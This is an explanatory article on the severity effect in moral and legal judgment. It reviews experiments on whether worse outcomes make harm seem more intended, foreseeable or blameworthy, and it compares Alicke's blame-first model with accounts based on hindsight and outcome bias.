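# How the severity of harm affects judgments that it was intended

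## What the effect is and what is being measured

The severity effect is people's tendency to judge a harm as more intentional, foreseeable or blameworthy when only the amount of harm increases. Psychologists and philosophers usually study it with a short story that has two endings. In a story by the psychologists Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman, a woman named Cynthia is driving home with her two brothers when they see a very large pile of leaves at the roadside. The younger brother asks her to drive through it. She does, and feels two bumps. In one ending, the bumps were large sticks, and the car is undamaged. In the other, they were two children hiding in the leaves, and both die.

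Cynthia makes the same choice, with the same knowledge, in both endings. Yet in *They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2021), 94% of the people who read that the children died would punish her, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison, while 85% of those who read about the sticks would not punish her at all.

Harsher punishment for a worse result is familiar from the law. The claim about severity that has caused most argument goes further: people who hear of the worse result also more readily call the harm deliberate. That is odd on its face, because whether someone meant to do a thing depends on her state of mind at the time, and the damage comes afterwards. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, bring out the oddity with a vase. Whether a person broke it intentionally would come to depend partly on what it was worth.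 (*Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the lawyers' term for the state of mind that a crime requires.)

### Five questions about one act

"Deliberate" is a loose word, and an experimenter has to replace it with something more exact. There are at least five candidates.

*Intent* is the agent's aim or plan to cause the harm. Giffin and Lombrozo illustrate it with two neighbours in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*. Annette lights a small fire in her backyard so that it will spread to the house next door, and it does. Blane lights a fire of the same size to burn some brush, and it spreads by accident. The act and the damage are the same, but only Annette meant to burn the house. In California she would face three to eight years for arson, while he would face at most six years, or perhaps only a fine, for unlawfully causing a fire.

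Acting intentionally is not quite the same as having an intention. People sometimes say that an agent did harm "intentionally" when the agent foresaw the harm but did not aim at it. In the standard example, from the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme knowing, and not caring, that it will harm the environment. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, report that 87% of respondents said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 29% said that it was his intention to harm it. When the philosopher Hugh McCann put both questions to the same people, the gap was wider, at 80% against 12%. So asking only whether someone acted "intentionally" does not measure intent.

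*Foresight* is the agent's knowledge or expectation, before acting, that the harm would or might follow. It comes in degrees. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that most American states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, a person causes a result "knowingly" if she is aware that it is practically certain, and recklessly if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it.

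*Negligence* is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A negligent person need not have thought of the harm, because her fault is that she should have been aware of it. Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* reports an experiment that shows how this differs from foresight. A mother tells her two-year-old to stand by the bathtub while she answers the phone in the next room, and she is gone for five minutes. Anna, the mother in one version, returns to find her son drowned, while Beth, the mother in the other, finds hers still standing there. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers agreed equally little that Anna (2.22) and Beth (2.25) had known an accident would happen, but they agreed more strongly for Anna (5.72) than for Beth (5.18) that she *should* have thought one highly probable.

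*Blame* is the fault that observers assign to the agent. It draws on the answers to the other four questions but is not the same as any of them. In the path model of the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Giffin and Lombrozo describe, an observer who has established that someone caused a harm first considers whether it was intentional. If it was, the observer looks at the person's reasons. If it was not, the observer considers whether the person should and could have acted differently, and can still blame her if so. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, conclude from a review of the field that people judge how *wrong* an act was mainly by the agent's mental states, whereas blame and punishment also depend on the damage. A rise in blame is therefore poor evidence of a rise in perceived intent.

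The five answers can differ in Cynthia's story. Nobes and Martin wrote several variants of it. In one, she knows that children in the area often play in roadside leaf piles and drives into one anyway. In another, she has forgotten this. In a third, a car swerves wildly towards her, and she steers into the leaves because she cannot otherwise avoid a crash. Suppose the children die in all three. Cynthia never intends to harm anyone. She foresees the risk only where she remembers the children, and where she has forgotten them she is merely negligent. In the version with the swerving car, there is little to blame her for. It is easy to deny that she hit the children "intentionally" in the last two variants, and a little harder in the first.

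Ratings from the second of Nobes and Martin's experiments partly support this. On scales from 0 to 10, 341 people rated Cynthia's negligence at 4.63 on average and her blame at 4.32, and both ratings were higher when the children died. Intent to harm averaged 0.22 and barely changed with the ending. But hardly anyone would suspect a woman with her brothers in the car of wanting to run over two children, so ratings of intent were near zero to begin with, and the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on them.

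The wording of the question mattered too. In the first experiment, Nobes and Martin asked to what extent Cynthia intended things "to turn out the way they did", and ratings were about two points *lower* when the children died. That makes sense if readers thought she had planned a harmless drive through some leaves. Nobes and Martin suspected that people were misreading the question, so in the second experiment they asked whether she intended to harm anyone.

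### How large is the effect?

For each of these questions, the severity effect is the mean rating under high harm minus the mean rating under low harm, all else equal. A positive effect means people see more intent, foresight, negligence or blame when the harm is greater.

The raw difference depends on the scale, and Nobes and Martin's runs from 0 to 10 where Kneer and his co-authors use 1 to 7. To compare studies, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around their mean. The result is Cohen's *d*:

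*d* = (mean under high harm − mean under low harm) / standard deviation

When the two groups are the same size, the standard deviation in the formula is the square root of the average of the two groups' squared standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde's best-known result comes from 32 professional French judges, who read a story about the mayor of a beach town. The mayor approves a new highway after his adviser warns him that it will harm the environment. Some judges read a mild version, in which the animals in the construction zone would only be disturbed for a while. The others read a severe version, in which the animals would die and things would not go back to normal. Agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment averaged 3.33 in the mild version and 5.18 in the severe one, with standard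 deviations of 1.76 and 1.74. Dividing the difference of 1.85 points by a standard deviation of about 1.75 gives a *d* of 1.06. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average judge who read the severe version saw more intentionality than roughly 85% of those who read the mild one. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few judges. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.58 to 3.11 points, which covers anything from a modest effect to a very large one.

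The size of *d* also depends on whether each participant reads one ending or both. In a between-subjects design, each person reads one ending, and the experimenter compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each person reads both endings and rates both agents. Kneer and Machery ran the bathtub story both ways, with 196 people reading about one mother and another 95 reading about both.

| Judgment | *d*, one version each | *d*, both versions | Rated both mothers the same |
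|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Impermissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Every effect shrank when people could see that the two mothers had done the same thing. The averages in the last column also don't describe most individuals. The effect of 0.24 toward blaming Anna more came entirely from 13% of people, while the other 87% blamed the two mothers equally.

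Showing participants both versions side by side brings out what they think on reflection, but it also makes the experimenter's aim fairly obvious, and participants who want to look consistent will give matching answers. Participants who see only one version cannot correct for an influence they cannot see. Kneer and Machery point out that ordinary moral and legal judgment is like this, since a juror or a neighbour hears about the accident that happened and rarely compares it with the one that did not. The larger numbers in the one-version column are probably the right guide to how people will react to a real disaster.

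### Foreseen severity and chance severity

The mayor's adviser tells him how bad the damage will be before he decides. His story involves *foreseen severity*, an amount of harm that the agent knew about when choosing to act. Cynthia's story involves *chance severity*, an amount of harm that depends on luck and that the agent could not have known, because what her car hits depends on who happens to be in the leaves. This distinction matters more than differences in scales or designs.

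When an experimenter varies the severity of the harm an agent foresees, the agent's mental state changes too. A mayor who expects animals to die has a stronger reason to stop than one who expects a temporary disturbance, and he goes ahead anyway. A judge who finds more intent in him may be reacting to that callousness rather than to the deaths themselves. Only chance severity keeps the agent's mental state the same while the outcome varies. *Do You Feel the Same?* (Frisch, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) starts from this arrangement, with two actors who have the same mental states, one of whom happens to harm somebody while the other does not.

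Chance severity also has weaknesses. Most stories that leave the damage to luck are about accidents, so the design that best isolates the outcome tends to leave little room for judgments of intent to rise. Many of these stories, including Cynthia's and the bathtub story, also compare a death with no harm, which is a cruder contrast than one between lesser and greater harm. Readers may still treat the outcome as information, concluding from the boy's drowning that leaving a toddler by a bath is riskier than they had thought.

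That last possibility is close to two better-known errors. *Hindsight bias*, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand, once it is known. *Outcome bias*, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied in experiments in 1988, is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Someone who agrees that a risk was tiny but condemns the gamble because it went wrong shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. The *side-effect effect*, or Knobe effect, is the finding that people call a foreseen bad side effect intentional but a foreseen good one not intentional. It compares bad outcomes with good ones, while the severity effect compares bad outcomes with worse ones. "Severity effect" is the most neutral of these names because it refers to a measured difference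 in ratings without implying that anyone has made a mistake.

Explanations of the effect disagree partly about whether observers are making a mistake. In the psychologist Mark Alicke's model of culpable control, people want to blame whoever did great damage, and they exaggerate the agent's intent, causal role and foresight to justify the blame. Other researchers attribute the effect to hindsight, which makes a terrible outcome look like something the agent must have foreseen, or should have. Observers may also get the facts right but call worse harms "intentional" more readily because moral badness is part of the word's meaning. Or they may be reasoning well. People who set out to do damage tend to do more of it than people who cause it by accident, so someone who doesn't know which happened can sensibly take the size of the damage as a clue.

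Studies also conflict on whether severity raises ratings of intent in the first place. The effect was large among the 32 French judges, but *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, by Strohmaier and Kneer, reports "limited and inconsistent" effects of outcome severity across five experiments with 1,446 participants. In those experiments, the moral character of a company director consistently affected judgments of how intentionally the director had brought about a harmful side effect. Kneer is also an author of the study of French judges. If the effect on intent does hold up, researchers still have to settle which of the four explanations accounts for it, and more than one could be correct.

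## The view that people blame first and read intent afterwards

In the first of the four explanations, Alicke argues that people often start with the wish to blame. A jury is supposed to work in the opposite order, establishing what the defendant did and what was in her mind before deciding whether she is guilty. A worse harm provokes a stronger wish to blame, so on this view it can also make the agent's state of mind look worse.

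### How the model works

Alicke set out the culpable control model in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000). Control means the freedom to bring about wanted outcomes and avoid unwanted ones. In this model, observers judge an agent's control over a harmful event by the links between the agent's mind, the agent's behaviour and the consequences.

| Link | What the observer asks | Judgment |
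|---|---|---|
| Mind to behaviour | Did she do it on purpose, knowing what she was doing? | Intention |
| Behaviour to consequence | Did her act produce the harm, or did something else? | Causation |
| Mind to consequence | Did she want the harm, and did she see it coming? | Desire and foresight |

In Cynthia's story the first two links are strong and the third is missing. She steered into the leaves on purpose and her car killed the children, but she neither wanted nor expected their deaths. Alicke classes this pattern as negligence. "Intention" on the first link therefore means only that the agent meant to perform the act. Intent to harm also depends on the third link, because the agent must have wanted the consequence.

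All of these judgments come in degrees. A plan can be more or less elaborate, and foresight can range from a vague premonition to a clear view of the danger. An observer can therefore raise a judgment somewhat without believing anything plainly false.

In the models of Fritz Heider, Kelly Shaver and others, an observer works through a series of questions, including whether the harm was intended, and assigns blame at the end. Alicke objects that such models describe how a rational person ought to proceed. Shaver did not claim that everyone follows the sequence, only that people who depart from it are more likely to make errors.

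Alicke adds a second process. When people learn of a harmful event, they have a *spontaneous evaluation*, a quick and mostly unconscious reaction for or against those involved. The agent's motives or the damage can trigger it, but so can things with no bearing on guilt, such as looks, reputation or race. A negative evaluation makes the observer want to blame whoever provoked it most. She then engages in what Alicke calls *blame validation*, still reviewing the evidence on the three links but in a way that favours the verdict she is already leaning towards.

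On this view, people can justify blame they have already assigned by accepting weaker evidence. Alicke cites an experiment in which mock jurors read the transcript of a murder trial, and some then watched a video of the crime scene. Those who saw it set a lower standard for conviction than those who saw no video or one from a different murder.

Observers can also read the same evidence differently. Alicke and two colleagues told people about a psychiatrist who had to decide whether to release a patient. Some of them learned that the psychiatrist let the patient go and that the patient soon assaulted a woman. They then rated facts from the case, for example that a court had sent the patient to hospital after an assault in a bar. People who had heard of a bad outcome blamed the psychiatrist more, and they also thought that the facts gave better support to the option the psychiatrist had rejected.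 (Hindsight could produce much the same result.)

Finally, people can look for evidence on only one side. In another of Alicke's studies, a subway passenger feels threatened by four teenagers who ask him for money, and he shoots one dead. Some participants learned that the teenagers were gang members with a history of robbery, and others that they were star athletes collecting for their football team. Two of the four witnesses favoured the prosecution, and each participant could choose three witnesses whose testimony to read. When the victims were athletes, 75% chose to read more from the prosecution's side, compared with 40% when they were gang members.

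Severity has its effect at the start, through the spontaneous evaluation. Alicke's example is a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster, in which a car rolls down a hill and either hits a tree stump or injures two people. Readers also learned that the owner might not have set the handbrake properly, and they blamed the owner more when people were hurt. On Alicke's account, the injuries made the handbrake lapse look more careless, which raised the blame. This explains why readers might exaggerate the owner's negligence, but not why they would see intent. Nothing in the story suggests that the owner wanted the car to hit anyone, and Alicke does not claim that readers thought so.

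The model allows for cases in which severity should not affect judgments of intent. If a man jumps out from behind a bush to startle a friend, and the friend dies of a heart attack, Alicke expects few observers to think the man caused the death on purpose, because the death is so far out of proportion to his aim. Clear evidence also leaves little room for distortion. Most people will excuse someone who does damage during an epileptic seizure, however much they dislike the result. So if severity does distort judgments of intent, it should do so most when little is known about what the agent was thinking, and short stories that spell out the agent's thoughts are poorly suited to detecting the effect.

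People often have no such information about real disasters. Alicke mentions the crash of TWA Flight 800 near Long Island in 1996, after which unfounded rumours of a military conspiracy soon spread. This is only an anecdote, and there is no milder crash to compare it with. *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent* (Staples and Plaks, 2024) provides better evidence on ambiguity. Its 1,451 participants read about homicides in which the killer had the death as a goal, was focused on the means, or both, or neither. When only one of the two kinds of intent was present, participants judged a killer from a stigmatised racial or political group more harshly than other killers. That fits Alicke's claim that people lower their standards of evidence for agents they dislike, although the two studies varied the killer's group rather than the amount of harm.

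### The speeding driver

Alicke's best-known evidence is the first of four experiments in *Culpable Causation* (1992). In it, 174 psychology students read about John, who is driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone. He is hurrying home to hide something from his parents, which is an anniversary present in one version and a vial of cocaine in the other. At an intersection he hits another car, and its driver suffers cuts, a broken collarbone and a fractured arm.

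Each student also read about one other thing that contributed to the crash: oil on the road, a tree branch covering John's stop sign, or the other driver running a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". The table shows how many named John.

| Other contributing cause | Hiding a present | Hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
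| Branch over the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| Other driver ran a stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| All versions | 43 of 87 (49%) | 69 of 87 (79%) |

The students also rated, from 0 to 10, how much John caused the accident and how responsible he was for it. Causation averaged 6.50 in the cocaine version and 5.70 in the present version, and responsibility averaged 6.98 and 6.10. Given the spread of the ratings, the difference in causation is a *d* of about 0.35, much smaller than the gap in the table. Forcing people to pick one cause probably turned modest shifts of opinion into changed answers.

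What John wanted to hide had no bearing on whether oil made his car skid, so the result is good evidence that disapproval of a person can affect a judgment that looks purely factual. It is only indirect evidence about severity, because Alicke varied John's motive and kept the injuries the same, and he asked about cause and responsibility, not about whether John meant to crash. A later experiment from his group measured intent, and a spiteful motive raised those ratings for an illness that the agent had not foreseen.

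In another of Alicke's stories, a homeowner shoots a presumed intruder in an upstairs bedroom. In one version the man is a violent burglar, and in the other he is the daughter's boyfriend, collecting clothes for a trip to the beach. The victim's identity is a matter of chance, and the homeowner knows the same things in both versions. Participants blamed the homeowner more for shooting the boyfriend. They also gave more causal weight to the homeowner's two beers and bad mood. Nobes and colleagues (2023) used a similar story and also found more blame and punishment when the dead man was an innocent family friend.

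Researchers usually test whether blame comes first with mediation analysis, a statistical check on whether one judgment accounts for a change in another. In the first homeowner study, the inflated ratings of cause did not account for the extra blame, which suggests that people blamed the homeowner and then adjusted their ratings of cause to match. In *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, Alicke, Ross Rogers and Sarah Taylor report a later analysis in which blame accounted for the judgments of cause and not the reverse. They also acknowledge that, across their studies, judgments of cause or intention sometimes account for blame and sometimes do not. Even a consistent pattern would leave doubt, because a correlation between two ratings that people give minutes apart is weak evidence of which judgment they formed first.

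### Intended harm looks larger

Intent can also affect how large a harm seems. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske showed this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive who made a bad investment. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, readers rated the harm 39% larger when the executive had done so on purpose, although the loss was the same.

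Being cheated by one's boss is arguably worse than suffering from the boss's mistake, even if the money lost is equal, so those readers might have been right. Ames and Fiske therefore also asked people to estimate the damage from a water shortage in dollars. People who read that a drought was responsible came within about $100 of the correct total, according to *Intent to Harm*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science. Estimates were higher when a person had caused the shortage deliberately. Intended harm still looked larger when Ames and Fiske paid people for accuracy, and when people could set punitive damages separately and so had no need to inflate the estimate to punish.

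Where the same person caused the harm either deliberately or by accident, Ames and Fiske also measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish. This desire statistically accounted for the whole difference in estimated harm. They could not run that test on the drought, because nobody was to blame for it. In a follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), they tried to measure the desire more directly, with methods borrowed from research on animal motivation. People who had learned of an intended harm chose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks. A second experiment measured how hard, how fast and for how long participants worked at blaming and punishing.

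If Alicke is also right, judgments of harm and judgments of intent could reinforce each other. Suppose an explosion at a factory kills several people and nobody yet knows the cause. The deaths make observers want to blame someone, so they become more willing to believe it was sabotage. Once they suspect sabotage, the damage looks greater to them, and they want to blame someone even more.

How far this goes depends on the strength of both influences. Say that one extra point of estimated harm adds *b* points of perceived intent, and one extra point of perceived intent adds *a* points of estimated harm. A first increase of one point in harm then comes back as a further *ab* points, which come back as (*ab*)², and so on. As long as *ab* is less than 1, the total is

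1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the loop adds about 10% to the original increase. If both are 0.7, the loop nearly doubles the increase. These values are invented, but they show that the loop matters only when both influences are strong. Ames and Fiske provide good evidence for *a*. The evidence for *b* is weaker, because Strohmaier and Kneer found inconsistent effects of severity on intent. If *b* is close to zero, the loop adds almost nothing.

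### The case for judging intent first

Alicke's main opponents are Bertram Malle and his colleagues Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe. Their path model of blame, developed at length in *A Theory of Blame* (2014), keeps the traditional order, in which an observer judges cause and intent before blaming anyone.

In an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle and his colleagues interpret the speeding driver case differently. Someone who rushes home to hide cocaine may well be more reckless than someone who rushes home to hide a present, and a more reckless driver probably did contribute more to the crash. Students could have reasoned this way from John's motive without first wanting to blame him. Alicke cannot rule this out because he did not ask the students how careful or reckless they thought John was.

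They also point to a 1982 study by the psychologist Frank Fincham, which did measure what people inferred about the agent's mind. When outcomes were more severe, people believed more strongly that the agent had wanted to do damage, and that belief predicted blame. If this result is right, severity affects judgments of intent, but people still infer intent before they blame, as the traditional view holds. Showing that severity raises ratings of intent would therefore not be enough to confirm Alicke's model, in which the wish to blame comes before the inference and distorts it.

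Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, studied what people want to know after they hear of a bad event. People tended to ask about cause, then about intent, then about reasons or whether the agent could have prevented the event. This counts against any theory that people care about intent only once they need to justify a verdict. It is less of a problem for Alicke, who accepts that observers consult the evidence, because people can ask about intent before they assign blame and still be too quick to conclude that the harm was intended.

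The two sides are closer than they first appear. Malle and his colleagues agree that people react badly to a harmful event almost at once, but they say that this reaction is to the event and becomes blame only when people have worked out who caused it and why. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor describe early blame as a hypothesis that people can revise. A hiker who gets a branch in the face may be angry for a second, then realise that the person in front didn't know anyone was so close behind, and hold no grudge. The two sides still disagree about whether the first reaction biases how people read the evidence. Malle and his colleagues say that to settle this, researchers would have to measure the reaction to the event separately from blame of the agent and track when each arises. Nobody had done so when they wrote the chapter.

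Another objection, from Kupfer and colleagues, is that if bad outcomes drive people to condemn the agent and revise their view of the agent's mind, it is hard to see why outcomes affect blame and punishment but not wrongness. Judgments of wrongness depend on the agent's state of mind, so if the damage persuades observers that the agent meant it, they should also find the act more wrong. Cushman (2008) offers an explanation that involves no distortion. He proposes that people evaluate mental states and causes in two separate, competing processes. Judgments of wrongness come from the evaluation of mental states, while blame draws on both, so people can blame someone for an accident without judging the act wrong.

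Alicke could reply that, in his model, the first reaction can raise blame directly, without changing how people see the evidence. It can also distort their judgments of cause, which would raise blame while leaving judgments of wrongness roughly unchanged. This reply is enough to defend the model as a theory of blame, but it is less helpful in explaining why severity affects judgments of intent. The more of the extra blame these two processes produce, the less reason there is to expect ratings of intent to change.

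The objection also assumes that the outcome doesn't affect judgments of wrongness, which is not always true. In Kneer and Machery's bathtub story, the outcome affected judgments of wrongness less than judgments of blame only among people who read both versions. Among people who read only one, it affected wrongness as much as blame. Hindsight could explain this, because someone with no wish to blame the mother might still conclude from the drowning that she should have seen the danger.

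## The view that a bad outcome makes harm look foreseeable

On the second explanation, observers can end up blaming someone too much without having wanted to blame her at all. Knowing how a story ends changes how dangerous its beginning looks. In the bathtub story, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The boy drowned, so a drowning must have been fairly likely when his mother left the room.
2. If it was likely, she knew about the danger or should have known.
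3. Either way, she was reckless or negligent.
4. Reckless and negligent parents deserve blame.

The observers go wrong at the first step, when they conclude from the drowning that it was likely. Unlikely things happen, and the mother's guilt depends on how likely a drowning seemed given what she knew when she went to the phone. The rest of their reasoning is fair, since a careful parent would have seen a high risk and one who did not could fairly be blamed. Alicke's observers, by contrast, bend the evidence to suit their verdict.

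### Overestimating what was predictable

The evidence for the mistake begins with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

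| Outcome | Estimate with no ending given | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students thought an outcome had been more likely when they believed it had happened. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, and the estimate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. The odds rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is worrying for judgments of accidents, since the worst ones are usually rare.

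The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution after early defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Readers of Alicke's psychiatrist story reinterpreted the facts in a similar way. But Fischhoff's students were very unlikely to want to blame anyone for a war in 1814, so this kind of distortion does not require a wish to blame.

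Asking people to set the ending aside did not help much either. Fischhoff told 80 more students how events had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points on average. He then asked 94 others to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the ending. Those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Jurors have a similar task when they work out how things looked to someone who did not know what would happen.

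Learning from an outcome can be rational. In Fischhoff's example, a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars can properly raise the estimate of their chances from 50% to 60% if they win a fifth. Fischhoff also could not show that any particular estimate was wrong, because nobody knows the true odds of a unique war. But his last experiment shows that people credit others with knowledge they could only have gained from the outcome. Even if readers learn something about baths from the drowning, that does not mean the mother could have known it beforehand.

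The same distinction arises in law. Outcomes are sometimes real evidence of how likely a harm was or how well someone made a decision, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for treating them inconsistently.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original has low replicability. But researchers have found hindsight bias with different materials, including surgeons' assessments of cases and voters' memories of their election predictions. The bias is probably real, though the effect sizes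 reported in 1975 are less certain.

### When people know the odds

If the only problem were that people overestimate the risk, telling them the true odds should solve it. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people the odds in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one of their stories, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead.

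Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. Each student saw both endings, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same rating, partly because many remembered their earlier answers. When Baron and Hershey asked eight students afterwards whether they should have taken the outcome into account, seven said no, although all seven had done so.

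In medical cases, people may suspect that the physician knew more than the story says, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when it would have won.

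In the last experiment, good luck even made worse reasoning look better. Students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, where a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but less sense after a red one. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

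Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overextend the sensible rule of judging a decision by its outcome. We rarely know everything a decision-maker knew, so a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident is fair evidence that somebody decided badly. But people keep using the rule when they already have all the relevant facts and the outcome adds no information about the decision. Baron and Hershey also allow that some readers may not have believed the odds given in the stories.

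The original experiment was tiny, but a larger study has replicated its result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation story in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person read only one ending and, before continuing, had to answer correctly that 8% of patients die. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). These are large effects, although they come from a single story.

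Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most people in this larger sample thought that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said that it definitely or probably should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (*d* = 0.64, confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Calling the effect a bias judges the majority by a standard that they do not accept.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are separate ways that a bad outcome can lead to a harsh judgment, and they can operate together. Baron and Hershey measured judgments of decision quality, not blame, so their experiments show that outcome bias exists but not how much it contributes to blame for accidents.

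### A flood before and after

Courts have to decide negligence after the harm has happened, based only on what the defendant could have known beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. In their study, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to half an hour of testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth, with slides of the witnesses. The city could pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, when no boats used it, in case ice and debris got stuck underneath and caused a flood.

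Some students heard the testimony as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. Others heard the same evidence as a trial in which the city had not hired the operator, a loose barge had blocked the river under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. They had to find the city liable if a flood had been likely enough to justify the expense of hiring the operator.

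*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, from Temple Law School, reports that 24% of students at the hearing wanted to hire the operator. After the flood, 56.9% said the city should have done so. The second figure combines two trial groups, and in one the judge warned students about hindsight and told them to think of other ways things could have turned out. The warning made no significant difference. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports more promising results from an instruction to jurors.

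The percentages are rough because the study had only 76 students, and they amount to about 6 people out of 25 and 29 out of 51. The hearing and the trial also differed in more than timing, since only the trial had a victim asking for money, and some students may have wanted to help the baker. But the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood, which is what hindsight should produce. The Jury Expert, a publication about trials, describes a similar result from Hastie and colleagues in 1999. A third of participants said beforehand that a railway should not be allowed to operate, and two thirds called the company negligent after a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals.

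Kamin and Rachlinski's students used a test of negligence from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. The test helps to answer a question that the experiments so far leave open, which is why a *worse* harm should look more negligent than a lesser one. Hindsight makes any known outcome look likelier, including a mild one.

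Suppose a city faces a 5% chance of a minor flood costing $200,000 and a 5% chance of a major one costing $800,000. Hiring an operator to prevent both would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $10,000 + $40,000 = $50,000, so not hiring one is reasonable. Now suppose hindsight adds ten percentage points to the judged probability of whichever flood occurs, about the average rise in Fischhoff's experiments.

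- After the minor flood, the expected loss seems to have been 15% of $200,000 plus 5% of $800,000, or $70,000. The city still looks careful.
- After the major flood, it seems to have been 5% of $200,000 plus 15% of $800,000, or $130,000. The city looks negligent.

In both cases the city made the same choice on the same information, and the observer made the same error about probability. Although the numbers are invented, the example shows that hindsight bias can produce a severity effect even if it is no stronger for severe harms than for mild ones. In experiments on legal judgment, the bias has tended to be stronger when the outcome was worse, which would widen the gap.

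### How much of the blame depends on negligence

If this explanation is right, people should blame an unlucky agent more because they think the agent was more careless, and the outcome should make little difference once carelessness is accounted for. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin tested this with the homeowner who kills a presumed intruder, in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (2023). In their first experiment, 300 mostly British participants read that he used either a gun or a baseball bat, and that the man he killed was either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend.

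People blamed him 1.12 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, for killing the boyfriend. They also judged him more negligent in that case, and a mediation analysis estimated that this difference alone would have raised blame by 1.68 points. But they blamed him slightly less for killing the boyfriend when perceived negligence was held equal. Perceived negligence also accounted for 1.66 points of the 2.00-point rise in punishment.

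A burglar's death is still a death, so the second experiment, with 241 people, compared the boyfriend's death with a burglar who escaped unhurt. It also included a homeowner who carried no weapon and only called out, startling the visitor, who fell down the stairs. With a gun or a bat, the homeowner seemed more negligent and more blameworthy when the boyfriend died. When he had only called out, the death made no reliable difference to negligence, blame, wrongness or punishment. That is difficult for Alicke's model, in which a terrible outcome should provoke blame however careful the agent was. (In 2004, Alicke and two colleagues had found a small rise in blame in a similar story with an unarmed homeowner.)

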